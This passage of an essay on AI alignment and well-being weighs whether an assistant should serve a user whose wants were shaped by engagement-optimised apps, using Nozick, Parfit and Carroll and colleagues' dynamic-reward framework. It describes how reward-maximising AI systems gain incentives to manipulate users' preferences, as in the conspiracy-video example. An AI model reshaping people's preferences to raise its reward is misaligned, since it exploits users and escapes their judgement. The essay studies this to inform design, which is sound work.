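Philosophers have a more developed account of how a bad origin can discredit a belief. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate it with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any justification for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply this reasoning to values. Their proponents claim that natural selection shaped people's values without tracking moral truth, and infer that those values are unjustified.

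A similar argument about Mira would have to assume both that optimisation for engagement shaped her sense that the evenings are good for her and that engagement doesn't track what is good for her. The second assumption is only partly true, since the TikTok users with a less tailored feed enjoyed it less. So her attraction to the app is still some evidence in its favour, though weaker than it would otherwise be.

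A calculation with invented numbers shows how much optimisation could weaken the evidence from Mira's attraction to an app. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an activity is good for her. If ordinary activities attract her 80% of the time when they are good for her and 20% of the time when they aren't, her attraction raises the estimate to 80%. An optimised app might attract her 90% of the time if it is good for her and 75% of the time if it isn't, in which case her attraction raises the estimate only to about 55%. As long as good apps attract her at least as often as bad ones, learning about the optimisation can't push the estimate below 50%. It can therefore take away evidence that the evenings are good for her, but evidence that they are bad would have to come from somewhere else, such as her sleep, her mood or what she says the next morning.

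Debunking arguments also risk proving too much, which is one of the main objections to the evolutionary kind. Natural selection shaped Mira's desire for friends, and it favoured whatever helped her ancestors to reproduce, not what would make her life go well. An assistant that discounted her fondness for the companion because of the process behind it would need to explain why it trusted her fondness for people. Dale and Saad distinguish global arguments, which target all of a person's values in some domain, from local ones, which target a few, and consider the global ones arguably the least plausible. A local argument against the companion would have to show that engagement training tracks Mira's good less well than natural selection and ordinary social life do. That may well be true, and researchers could test it, but the fact that something shaped her want doesn't establish it.

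Dale and Saad were mainly concerned with AI systems powerful enough to cause catastrophes. They suggest that if a personal assistant can significantly affect only its user, there may be nothing wrong with aligning it with that user's preferences. Their argument also applies to beliefs, which can be true or false, unlike a desire for ice cream. If Mira claims that her evenings are good for her, the app's history gives the assistant a reason to want better evidence. But the willing Mira may claim only that she enjoys them. Although people sometimes mistake wanting for liking, she is in a better position to know than her assistant.

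## If the user is content, is anything wrong?

Suppose the willing Mira is right that she enjoys her evenings. She sleeps enough, does her job properly and regrets nothing. Many people would still feel uneasy about how she lives, without being able to say what she is missing.

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) gives the best-known argument that a contented person can be missing something. He imagines a machine that gives people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. A user floats in a tank while it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences from a library, but while she is inside she doesn't know they are artificial. Everybody else can use a machine too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

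He thinks people would refuse, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is not brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have built. Nozick then imagines better machines, including one that turns its users into the people they would like to be and one that produces whatever results they would have achieved. These machines disturb him too, because they would live people's lives for them.

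In 1989 he added an example without a machine. Few parents would want their child to have a happy life in which, without his ever finding out, his friends laughed at his art, his partner had affairs and his children detested him. Such a man wants people to love him, and he enjoys his life because he thinks they do.

Nozick's target is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If hedonism is true, refusing the machine is a mistake. Most people do refuse, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that this doesn't prove hedonism false, because a majority can value something that has no value in itself. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Most people supposedly refuse because they care about reality as well as how life feels. If so many people care about reality, the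 best explanation is that contact with it is good for them in itself. A critic can block the argument by finding a better explanation for the refusals.

### Why people refuse the machine

Weijers (2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*) gave the 1974 version of the thought experiment to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven found that 71% of people refused the machine in a shorter version. But some of these refusals had little to do with preferring reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's test rejected part of the story, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Another 9% said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing. Philosophers were no better than other people at accepting the story as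 given.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people mainly want to keep whatever life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. Weijers's *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013) describes a study of two groups of electricity customers who had different combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred their own combination, and only 6% wanted the other group's. To test his suspicion, De Brigard reversed Nozick's choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and decide whether to stay. Vlad's *Re-examining Nozick’s Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* reports the results for four versions, which described the real life outside differently.

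Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by asking students about a stranger called Boris. Half of Boris's life has been real and half has taken place in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. He must now choose one permanently, and the students said which would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked 81 people about the same choice but made the two lives equally happy.

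| Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Stay inside; real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Stay inside; no details about real life | 46% |
| Stay inside; real life is nothing like life so far | 59% |
| Stay inside; real life is as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, if the machine is far more enjoyable | 55% |
| Boris, if both lives are equally happy | 10% |

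The Monaco result is the most surprising, because half the students stayed in the machine even though leaving would have given them reality and, presumably, plenty of pleasure. That is hard to explain if people care only about reality, or only about pleasure. But De Brigard had only about 24 students in each group, so the difference between 46% and 59% amounts to three people.

Basil Smith, another critic, points out that leaving De Brigard's machine would also have meant losing everyone the students knew, so they may have chosen to stay for those relationships and not out of attachment to the familiar. Smith's own experiments suggest that this made status quo bias look stronger than it was, though Weijers thinks some bias remains. Smith also argues that no survey can put people in the state of mind of someone who really faces such a decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies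 that a calmer judgement may be a better guide to what is valuable.

A later test by Weijers supports Smith's point about relationships. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers reports that 42% of 140 Americans thought it best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine. The share was 68% in another group, who read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact either way. Much of the attraction of real life therefore seems to be other people. If so, the risk that Mira could lose friends because of her evenings is a more serious worry than the evenings being artificial.

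Rowland objects that Boris, in Weijers's scenario, gets far more pleasure from the machine than from reality. Someone could think that reality is good for Boris and still advise him to take the machine because the extra pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the pleasure equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, but when they explained their choices, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

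A more serious problem is that Boris would give up no pleasure by choosing the real life in this version. Even someone who was 99% sure that only pleasure matters would have a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too. The result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it. Weijers's 55% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and he concludes that his version neither refutes nor supports hedonism.

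The wording also matters. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with an "experience pill", the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar than a tank, and this one changed how people felt without giving them a false world. A feed doesn't give Mira a false world either, since she knows she is on her sofa watching videos. Even someone who agrees with Nozick about the machine could reasonably think her evenings are worth having.

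### Three views of Mira's good

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) divides theories of well-being into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for Mira is the happiest one. Her enjoyment counts in favour of her evenings, and the company's motives matter only if they affect how she feels. But even if she enjoys her evenings, they may not be the best choice, since she might enjoy choir practice more or be happier overall if she went out twice a week.

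On desire-fulfilment theories, the best thing for Mira is whatever best fulfils her desires throughout her life. Parfit thinks such theories should count only desires about her own life. Otherwise, if she once hoped a sick stranger would recover, his recovery would benefit her even if she never heard about it. But if she wants her companion to miss her and it doesn't, she is worse off even if she never finds out, because that desire is about her own life. She isn't worse off in this way if she wants only an entertaining conversation, because she gets one.

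On objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities and awareness of true beauty, and the bad things might include being deceived or manipulated. Mira could find several of the good things on her feed, especially if she watches films or learns a language. But she might also be worse off because a company is manipulating her, even if she finds it pleasant.

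Parfit ends with a theory that combines the others, in which the best thing for a person is to do worthwhile things while strongly wanting to do them. There might then be no value in enjoying worthless things, or in doing worthwhile things without enjoying them. If so, an assistant that nagged Mira into an evening class she hated wouldn't do her much good.

### When the want itself can be engineered

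Many philosophers think desire theories avoid Nozick's objection, because most people want to live in reality and the machine would frustrate that desire. But some people want to plug in, and on these theories the machine would be good for them. Bramble doubts in *The Experience Machine* (2016) that desire theories escape the problem. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for desire theories too.

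This matters more if a company can change what people want. It could make people who would hate the idea of its machine want one, then sell it to them. On a simple desire theory, the machine would then be good for them, even though the company hadn't improved it.

*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, in which minor brain surgery makes people want everything that happens. Afterwards nothing frustrates them, and they sink into lethargy because they have no reason to change anything. A theory that measures well-being by fulfilled desires implies that they should have the operation. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' experiment moved slightly in this direction, since their tastes shifted towards what they expected the feed to supply.

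The paper's solution is to weight a fulfilled desire by how desirable its object is for that person. Someone who wanted every injustice in the world to happen would then gain little from getting her wish. This blocks the desire machine, but only by adding a standard that doesn't depend on what the person wants. An assistant that used it would need to judge how desirable four hours of videos are for Mira, and desire theories were attractive partly because they seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

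### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit has a simpler example of an engineered want, in which he tells you that he is about to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't painful unless it goes unfulfilled for an hour, and he will give you all the supplies you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life stays the same.

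Most people would turn down Parfit's offer of daily injections of an addictive drug, and would regret the addiction if he went ahead anyway. But some theories, which Parfit calls summative, measure how well a life goes by adding up fulfilled desires and subtracting unfulfilled ones, weighted by strength. Suppose your desire for the drug each morning has a strength of 10 and is always fulfilled, while your unfulfilled wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 each day. Each day then adds a net 8 points, so by this measure you are 2,920 points better off after a year. Parfit finds it implausible that the injections have done you any good.

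Ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have doesn't solve the problem. Someone in severe pain wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so this rule implies that the pain isn't bad for her. Frankfurt's test avoids this particular difficulty because she does want her desire for relief to move her to act.

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Even after taking the morning cravings into account, you would prefer a life without the addiction. Similarly, the unwilling Mira may want the app strongly every night of the month, but she prefers a life in which she doesn't, and on Parfit's view thirty fulfilled cravings don't outweigh that preference.

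Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, finds it hard to imagine someone strongly wanting a drug injection, getting it, still wanting it while it happens and feeling no pleasure. If it does bring pleasure, he thinks the drug is like a morning coffee that never runs out, and the word "addiction" makes it sound worse than it is. He also doubts that a weak global preference should always defeat stronger daily desires. Someone with a severe religious upbringing might regularly enjoy an innocent pleasure and wish she didn't. Heathwood thinks it would be best for her to lose the aversion and, if she can't, to enjoy the pleasure anyway.

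His first objection is weaker if wanting can be as independent of liking as Robinson and Berridge believe. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless were at least close to Parfit's case. His example of the religious upbringing is harder to answer, because it shows that a global preference can itself result from questionable influences.

### Could a company engineer the global preference?

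Parfit's drug changes what you want each morning but not how you view the addiction. A more thorough drug would also make you glad to be an addict. If only global preferences counted, there would be no reason to object once you had taken it.

Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new life in a city you don't like, with friends and a career that don't interest you, and you can never go back. He also gives you a pill that will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would end up with far more of your desires fulfilled than if you had refused. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, although he wouldn't choose it himself and doesn't think it irrational to refuse. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues instead that taking a similar pill could be worse for a happy person who would rather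 honour her present attachments, even if it made her more satisfied.

Global preferences are the clearest guide when a person would prefer the same life whichever one she was living. Both before and after the injection, Parfit's addict prefers to be free of the drug. The converted Mira's preference has changed, so the life she prefers depends on when we ask her. Nobody knows what the willing Mira would prefer if she had never installed the app.

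A company would probably find it harder to change a global preference than a nightly one. Mira's view of how her life should go depends on her job, her friends and her plans, and an app that learns from clicks and messages gets little direct information about them. But that view might still change. In two of the chatbot experiments, people's opinion of social media and their interest in AI companionship shifted, though the effects were small and neither experiment measured what people wanted from their lives as a whole. Asking Mira about her life instead of her evening gives her some protection against having her wants engineered, but researchers don't yet know how much.

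### Evenings instead of a lifetime

The case against Mira's apps is weaker than the case against Nozick's experience machine, partly because she uses them for only four hours a day. Nozick accepted that the machine might give pleasures that are "quite acceptable in limited doses", and even thought it might teach people things or change them for the better. In the rest of her day, Mira can still do things, be brave or kind, and meet people. But four hours is a quarter of a 16-hour waking day, so every eight years she spends two years' worth of waking time on her phone.

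The user also chooses again each evening, which Vlad thinks makes the apps a harder test than Nozick's machine. Vlad imagines a version of the machine that people can try for an hour and leave whenever they like, while remembering their real lives. They might start out of curiosity, then find ordinary pleasures dull by comparison. They would see less of their friends, grow lonely and go back for longer, telling themselves they could stop at any time. Vlad expects many more people to accept this machine than the original.

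Allcott and colleagues found that using an app makes people want to use it more, which supports part of this story. But most of the people they studied didn't become isolated, and real apps are much less satisfying than a perfect machine.

The user of Nozick's machine is also mistaken about almost everything in her life, whereas Mira knows that her companion is software. Nozick's example of the deceived man therefore applies to Mira only if she is wrong about something that matters to her, for example if she believes that the companion lies awake worrying about her.

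Nozick was also troubled by being alone in an illusion. He thought a machine that gave everyone coordinated parts of the same illusion would be less objectionable, but still objectionable, because people want to share a world and want that world to be real. A feed partly meets both wishes. Real people made many of the videos, some show real places, and Mira can talk to her friends about them. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) gives the example of Second Life, an online virtual world with an artificial landscape, whose users find meaning and fulfilment there and can meet one another. Mira's companion is closer to Nozick's original machine, because no other person takes part in their conversations.

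### Can a chatbot be a friend?

If the companion is Mira's friend, she isn't spending those hours alone. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that an AI companion can't be a friend, at least in the central sense of the word. In that sense, friends care about each other's good for its own sake, they both know this and welcome it, and they do things together. Lott and Hasselberger agree with the usual objection that a chatbot doesn't care about the user, but they think there is also a problem on the user's side.

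To be a friend to the companion, Mira would have to want things to go well for it. Some argue that nothing can go well or badly for a chatbot, because software has no needs or interests apart from those of the people who make and use it. Living things have a good of their own, so if Mira stays up late with a sick dog, she may be helping the dog. If she stays up so that her companion won't feel abandoned, she is helping nobody, except perhaps the company that runs it.

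Defenders of friendship with machines mostly accept that it is one-sided. The roboticist Kate Darling compares it to keeping pets and points out that people can care about something that doesn't care back. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposes the term "e-friendship" for a bond in which a person likes a robot, wants to be with it and feels committed to it. She thinks these bonds can bring many of the same health and happiness benefits as human company.

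Lott and Hasselberger have a good answer to the comparison with pets: a dog has a welfare that its owner can care about. Their answer depends on chatbots having no welfare, which they claim only of current kinds of system. Anyone who thinks these systems might have interests of their own would reject that answer. Jecker's claim about benefits doesn't depend on whether chatbots have a welfare, but in the trials so far, companion chatbots have brought brief comfort and little lasting change in well-being.

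Jecker also accepts that robots don't like people back, so both sides agree that mutual care is missing. They disagree about whether the relationship is still a friendship. How much Mira loses without mutual care depends partly on which theory of well-being is right. On a hedonistic theory, she loses nothing if the companion's attention feels just as good as a friend's. On a desire theory, she loses something only if she wants it to care about her. If mutual love belongs on the objective list, as Parfit suggests it might, her conversations lack one of the most important goods however much she enjoys them.

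But reading a novel involves no mutual love either, and nobody thinks that makes it bad for people. Lott and Hasselberger allow for treating an AI system as a work of art or a fictional character. If Mira has dinner with friends at weekends and thinks of her AI companion as a character she enjoys talking to, the companion doesn't need to provide the mutual love she already gets from her friends.

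Lott and Hasselberger also warn that products sold as friends may weaken people's ability to make real ones. Short trials can't rule out this effect in someone who has used a companion every night for years. If the companion is the only one Mira confides in, she may be content and still have nobody who cares how she is. Cancelling her subscription wouldn't give her a friend, though, and she would lose conversations she enjoys.

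## When preferences change, which ones should the system serve?

Anyone who builds an assistant for Mira has to turn these questions into a rule for scoring its actions. The usual method is to learn a reward function, which scores each action by how much the person values it, and then train the assistant to earn the highest total. This works well only if the person's scores stay the same. Last winter Mira would have given an assistant a high score for limiting the app, but the converted Mira would give it a low score for doing so.

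*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with an example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and the problem is harder if its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. The assistant may then have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, in which case she ends up content with a life that would have horrified her at the start.

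### A judge that the AI can change

Engineers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward MDP is:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
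- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

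The important change is in T, because one action can now alter both the world and the person who will score the next action. A person in one cognitive state can also score steps the AI takes while she is in another, as when Mira judges today what an assistant did for her last winter.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the designer can use it. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no such policy exists.

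An ordinary MDP could store Mira's tastes in its state, like any other fact about the world. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can reproduce any rule for scoring a whole course of events, as long as its state includes the full history. But the designer still has to choose which rule it reproduces.

### When influence pays

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his old self. Bob scores the system's actions as follows:

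| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over n steps, doing nothing scores 10n. Showing videos every time scores −100 for the first exposure and 100 for each later one, or 100n − 200 in total. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but the videos score higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100). A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he would have refused at the start.

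Someone who likes this way of adding up scores could object that Bob's −100 is too small. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should give the first video a worse score the longer its effect would last. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues give another example in which this assumption fails badly. Before being influenced, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions would rather the AI did nothing, but keeping the person influenced earns 20 a step and leaving them alone earns 5, so the system influences them anyway.

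Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's reward functions change with how they would have changed if the AI had done nothing, which they call the natural reward evolution. A way of scoring policies creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best makes the person's reward functions evolve differently from that baseline. The definition includes side effects, so the AI needn't be aiming at the change.

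Their Theorem 1 generalises the arithmetic of Bob's case. It assumes a finite process without randomness, with only two cognitive states and a change that can't be reversed. (Bob can recover, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover him.) Let r₁ be an average score per step that the AI can sustain after influencing the person, and r₀ the best long-run average it can earn without ever doing so. If

r₁ − r₀ > ε

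for some positive number ε, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The horizon is the number of steps over which the system tries to maximise its total. Influencing the person has a fixed cost, while the benefit keeps growing, so after enough steps h the advantage exceeds εh.

Making a system plan only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it can also lead the system to choose clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click now but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later scores. A system that plans only one step ahead ignores those later scores, so it chooses the clickbait every time. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to get users to form a habit.

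There may be no safe length in between. In one case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, the AI can't influence the person within one step. Over 2 to 5 steps it can, but influencing them isn't the best policy. It becomes the best policy over 6 to 15 steps, but not over 16 or more.

Companies may not know how far ahead their systems effectively plan. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation without planning later ones, but it based the choice on predicted watch time for the whole session. If a company repeatedly retrains such a system on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system approaches the same policy as one that plans ahead. Real platforms don't fully meet these conditions, and nobody has measured how strong the effect is in practice. Still, the engineers behind Mira's feed can't rule out long-term influence just because their system picks one video at a time.

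### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which specifies whose judgement counts. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the AI's step at time t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in θₜ at time t, and ends in θₙ. P₀ is a probability calculated assuming that the AI does nothing. The sums run over all n steps, and the AI maximises their expected value.

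| Objective | Formula | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through each moment judges it |
| Final | Σ r(θₙ, t) | People often judge better in hindsight |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The AI can't improve its score by changing the judge |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · r(θ, t) | People can still grow in the ways they would have without the AI |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | The AI can't influence the person at all |
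| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | The AI doesn't plan to exploit later changes |
| Privileged | Σ r(φ, t), where φ is a cognitive state that the designer trusts | The right judge decides |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ rates at least as highly as inaction, with no such policy better for some θ and worse for none | No version of the person loses out |

A system that maximises real-time reward converts Bob. Recommender systems come close to using this objective if their developers train them to maximise engagement over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

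Final reward gives an AI even more freedom, because the person's original preferences no longer count. Converting Bob increases the reward even over a single step, since the converted Bob then scores the video that converted him. Training chatbots on human ratings is somewhat similar, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

Initial reward seems safer, but it can lock in whatever preferences a person has when the system first meets him. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system will keep showing him the videos. If he then recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Updating its model of him regularly may not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more of the videos.

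Optimizing for initial reward can also turn a person into someone who hates the result. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is living as a poet, he hates it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he now scores every step at −10. Under final reward, the best policy is to push him until the last step and then stop, so that he regains his ambition by the end and gives his approval.

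The natural shifts objective doesn't help Derek either. Without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious, so the system would still judge outcomes by his ambition. Carroll and colleagues add that a system with this objective wouldn't help people improve more than they would have alone.

The constrained objective leaves Derek and Bob alone, but in most of the examples it requires the AI to stay inactive. It would also rule out an effective therapy chatbot. A myopic system still chooses clickbait and can't carry out useful plans that take several steps.

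Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right judge. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example, but its judge is an idealised person who doesn't exist and can't be asked. Even a well-chosen judge may approve a plan that leaves the actual person in a different state of mind, as the ambitious Derek does.

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. The objective works well for Taylor, who can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and whom an AI could persuade either way. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. For Bob and Derek, however, the only option that meets the objective is inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will happen in many settings, and suggest that designers should then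 ask whether to build the system at all.

### The same numbers, opposite intuitions

Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores the nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and scores it 100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the video system to leave Bob alone. A rule that depends only on the scores and how the system's actions change them has to treat the two cases alike.

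A designer could add more detail to the scores, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can elicit everything relevant in practice. Someone choosing between the two cases would want to know how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from people whose moral judgements shifted between sessions. Two groups came to rely on fewer features of the scenarios, and their choices became more predictable. The judgements alone don't show whether these people had worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later judgements, or had stopped weighing all the information, in which case it should probably ignore the change.

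### One user and two AI systems

All of these examples involve a single AI system, whereas Mira's assistant must handle changes that other systems caused. The following derivation applies the paper's definitions to the converted Mira, using invented numbers, and is not in the paper.

Each month the assistant can do nothing or limit her apps. Suppose that her subscription renews itself, so if the assistant does nothing she spends four hours a night on them. If it sets a limit, she spends one. A month of four-hour nights turns the earlier Mira, who wanted to cut down, into the converted Mira, and a month of limits turns her back. Real people don't change so quickly or so reliably. Her scores for each month are:

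| | Do nothing (four hours) | Limit (one hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Mira | 1 | 3 |
| Converted Mira | 5 | 2 |

T, the rule for how the world and Mira change, includes everything the feed and the companion do. The inaction baseline removes only the assistant's own actions, so the natural reward evolution is by definition the one in which the feed converts her, and an assistant that sets a limit counts as the system influencing her. Doing nothing therefore leads Mira away from her old self, whereas it led Bob back to his.

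The assistant plans four months ahead. It may arrive before her conversion or after it, and the best policies are:

| Objective | Arrives before | Arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Final | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Initial | Limit every month | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Limit in the first month only | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing | Do nothing |
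| Myopic | Limit every month | Do nothing |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen judge | Depends on the chosen judge |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The natural shifts objective serves the amplified preference. If the assistant arrives late, the objective scores all four months by the converted Mira's preferences, and doing nothing wins 20 to 8. If the assistant arrives early, it limits the apps in the first month, which keeps Mira as she was, and then stops, for a total of 3 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 18. She still wants the limit in the second month, but the objective already uses the scores of the person the feed would have made her, so it serves an amplified preference she doesn't yet have.

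Under the constrained objective, the assistant may not undo the conversion. A limit in any of the first three months would change who Mira is the next month, which the constraint forbids. A limit in the fourth month would be allowed, but the converted Mira scores it lower than doing nothing. If the assistant arrives before the conversion, it must also let the feed convert her, because preventing that would count as influence.

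ParetoUD gives the converted Mira a veto. She scores four months of inaction at 20, and each month of limits lowers that score by 3, so she blocks every limit. She has this veto even if the assistant arrives before her conversion, because the definition counts every cognitive state that some policy could lead to, and doing nothing leads to hers. The earlier Mira could ask for a limit every day and still be overruled by a later self who would exist only if the assistant refused.

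With initial reward, the assistant's behavior depends on when it was installed. An assistant that learned Mira's preferences last autumn would limit her apps permanently, even if she later made real friends through the feed. One that learned them this spring would keep using those scores and leave the apps alone, even if she came back from a fortnight at her sister's wanting one hour again. Measured against the inaction baseline, this second assistant would have influenced nobody, but it would be preserving the feed's effect on her preferences.

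A myopic assistant does whatever the present Mira wants. The results for real-time and final reward depend on the size of the numbers. If the earlier Mira gave a one-hour month 8 instead of 3, setting limits every month would score highest under both. For an assistant that arrives late, limits would total 26 under real-time reward and 32 under final reward, compared with 20 for doing nothing. The other rows wouldn't change, because they depend only on which option each Mira prefers.

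The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a compromise in which a person weights her different selves and averages their scores. In a given month, a limit gives the earlier Mira 2 points and takes 3 from the converted Mira. If the earlier Mira has weight w, the limit wins when 2w > 3(1 − w), which means w > 0.6. Pettigrew's theory is about people making their own decisions, so an assistant that used it would need a source for the weights, and the converted Mira would presumably choose a low w.

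The unwilling Mira fits the framework less neatly because she holds both attitudes at once. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn about how that person currently evaluates the AI's actions. Her scores would resemble the converted Mira's if the method learns from her clicks, but the earlier Mira's if it learns from what she says, in which case even a myopic assistant would help her cut down. Nobody has a record from which to fill in the first row of the willing Mira's scores.

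### A baseline without the feed

One response is to change the baseline by defining natural reward evolution as how Mira would develop without the amplifying system. The feed's effect would then count as influence, and a limit could count as removing that influence.

Suppose the assistant arrives after Mira's conversion and the baseline is a world in which the feed and companion vanish today. In that world, Mira would stay converted for the first month and return to her earlier self for the other three. The constrained objective now requires the assistant to limit her apps from the start, because that is the only way to match this sequence. Under natural shifts, the assistant would set no limits in the first month and limit her apps in the remaining three.

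If the baseline is a world in which the apps never existed, natural shifts favours a limit every month, by 12 to 4. No policy can satisfy the constrained objective, because Mira is already converted in the month the assistant arrives and no policy can change that month. Under ParetoUD, the veto passes to the earlier Mira in both of these worlds. The comparison is now with four months of one-hour evenings, which she scores at 12. Each month of four-hour evenings would lower that score by 2 points, so she can block them all.

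So the same assistant has opposite duties to the same woman, depending on which hypothetical world a designer uses as a baseline. Choosing that baseline is hard. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers who measure how much platforms amplify content have compared them with chronological feeds, other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform, and still disagree about which comparison is best.

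Mira's evening would be quite different under each of these baselines. Judging by the experiments that replaced ranked feeds with simpler ones, she would still spend most of her usual time on a chronological or random feed. If the platform vanished, she might replace it with another app, and the baseline would then include a different amplifying system. Her evening would also depend on whether the feed disappeared only for her or for her friends too.

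A designer also has to decide which influences to remove, although the baseline was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. Novels and songs raise the same difficulty here as they do for anyone who discounts a want because of its origin.

### Limits on influence, and other standards

Kanwal and Tran build on the dynamic-reward framework. They argue that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real cases, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would therefore allow an AI to influence people's preferences within limits. One limit caps the total distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline, and another caps the distance at any one time. They let designers choose the baseline, which for an educational system might be a human tutor.

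In Mira's case, what the limit on the total allows also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose her preference is measured by the hours she wants each night, and the assistant has a budget of 3 over four months. If the baseline is inaction, she would want four hours throughout. An immediate return to one hour then uses 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, while bringing her down by half an hour a month uses 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3, so only the gradual change is allowed. If the baseline is a world in which the apps never existed, she starts 3 hours away from it. The immediate return then uses exactly 3 and the gradual change uses 9, so only the immediate return is allowed.

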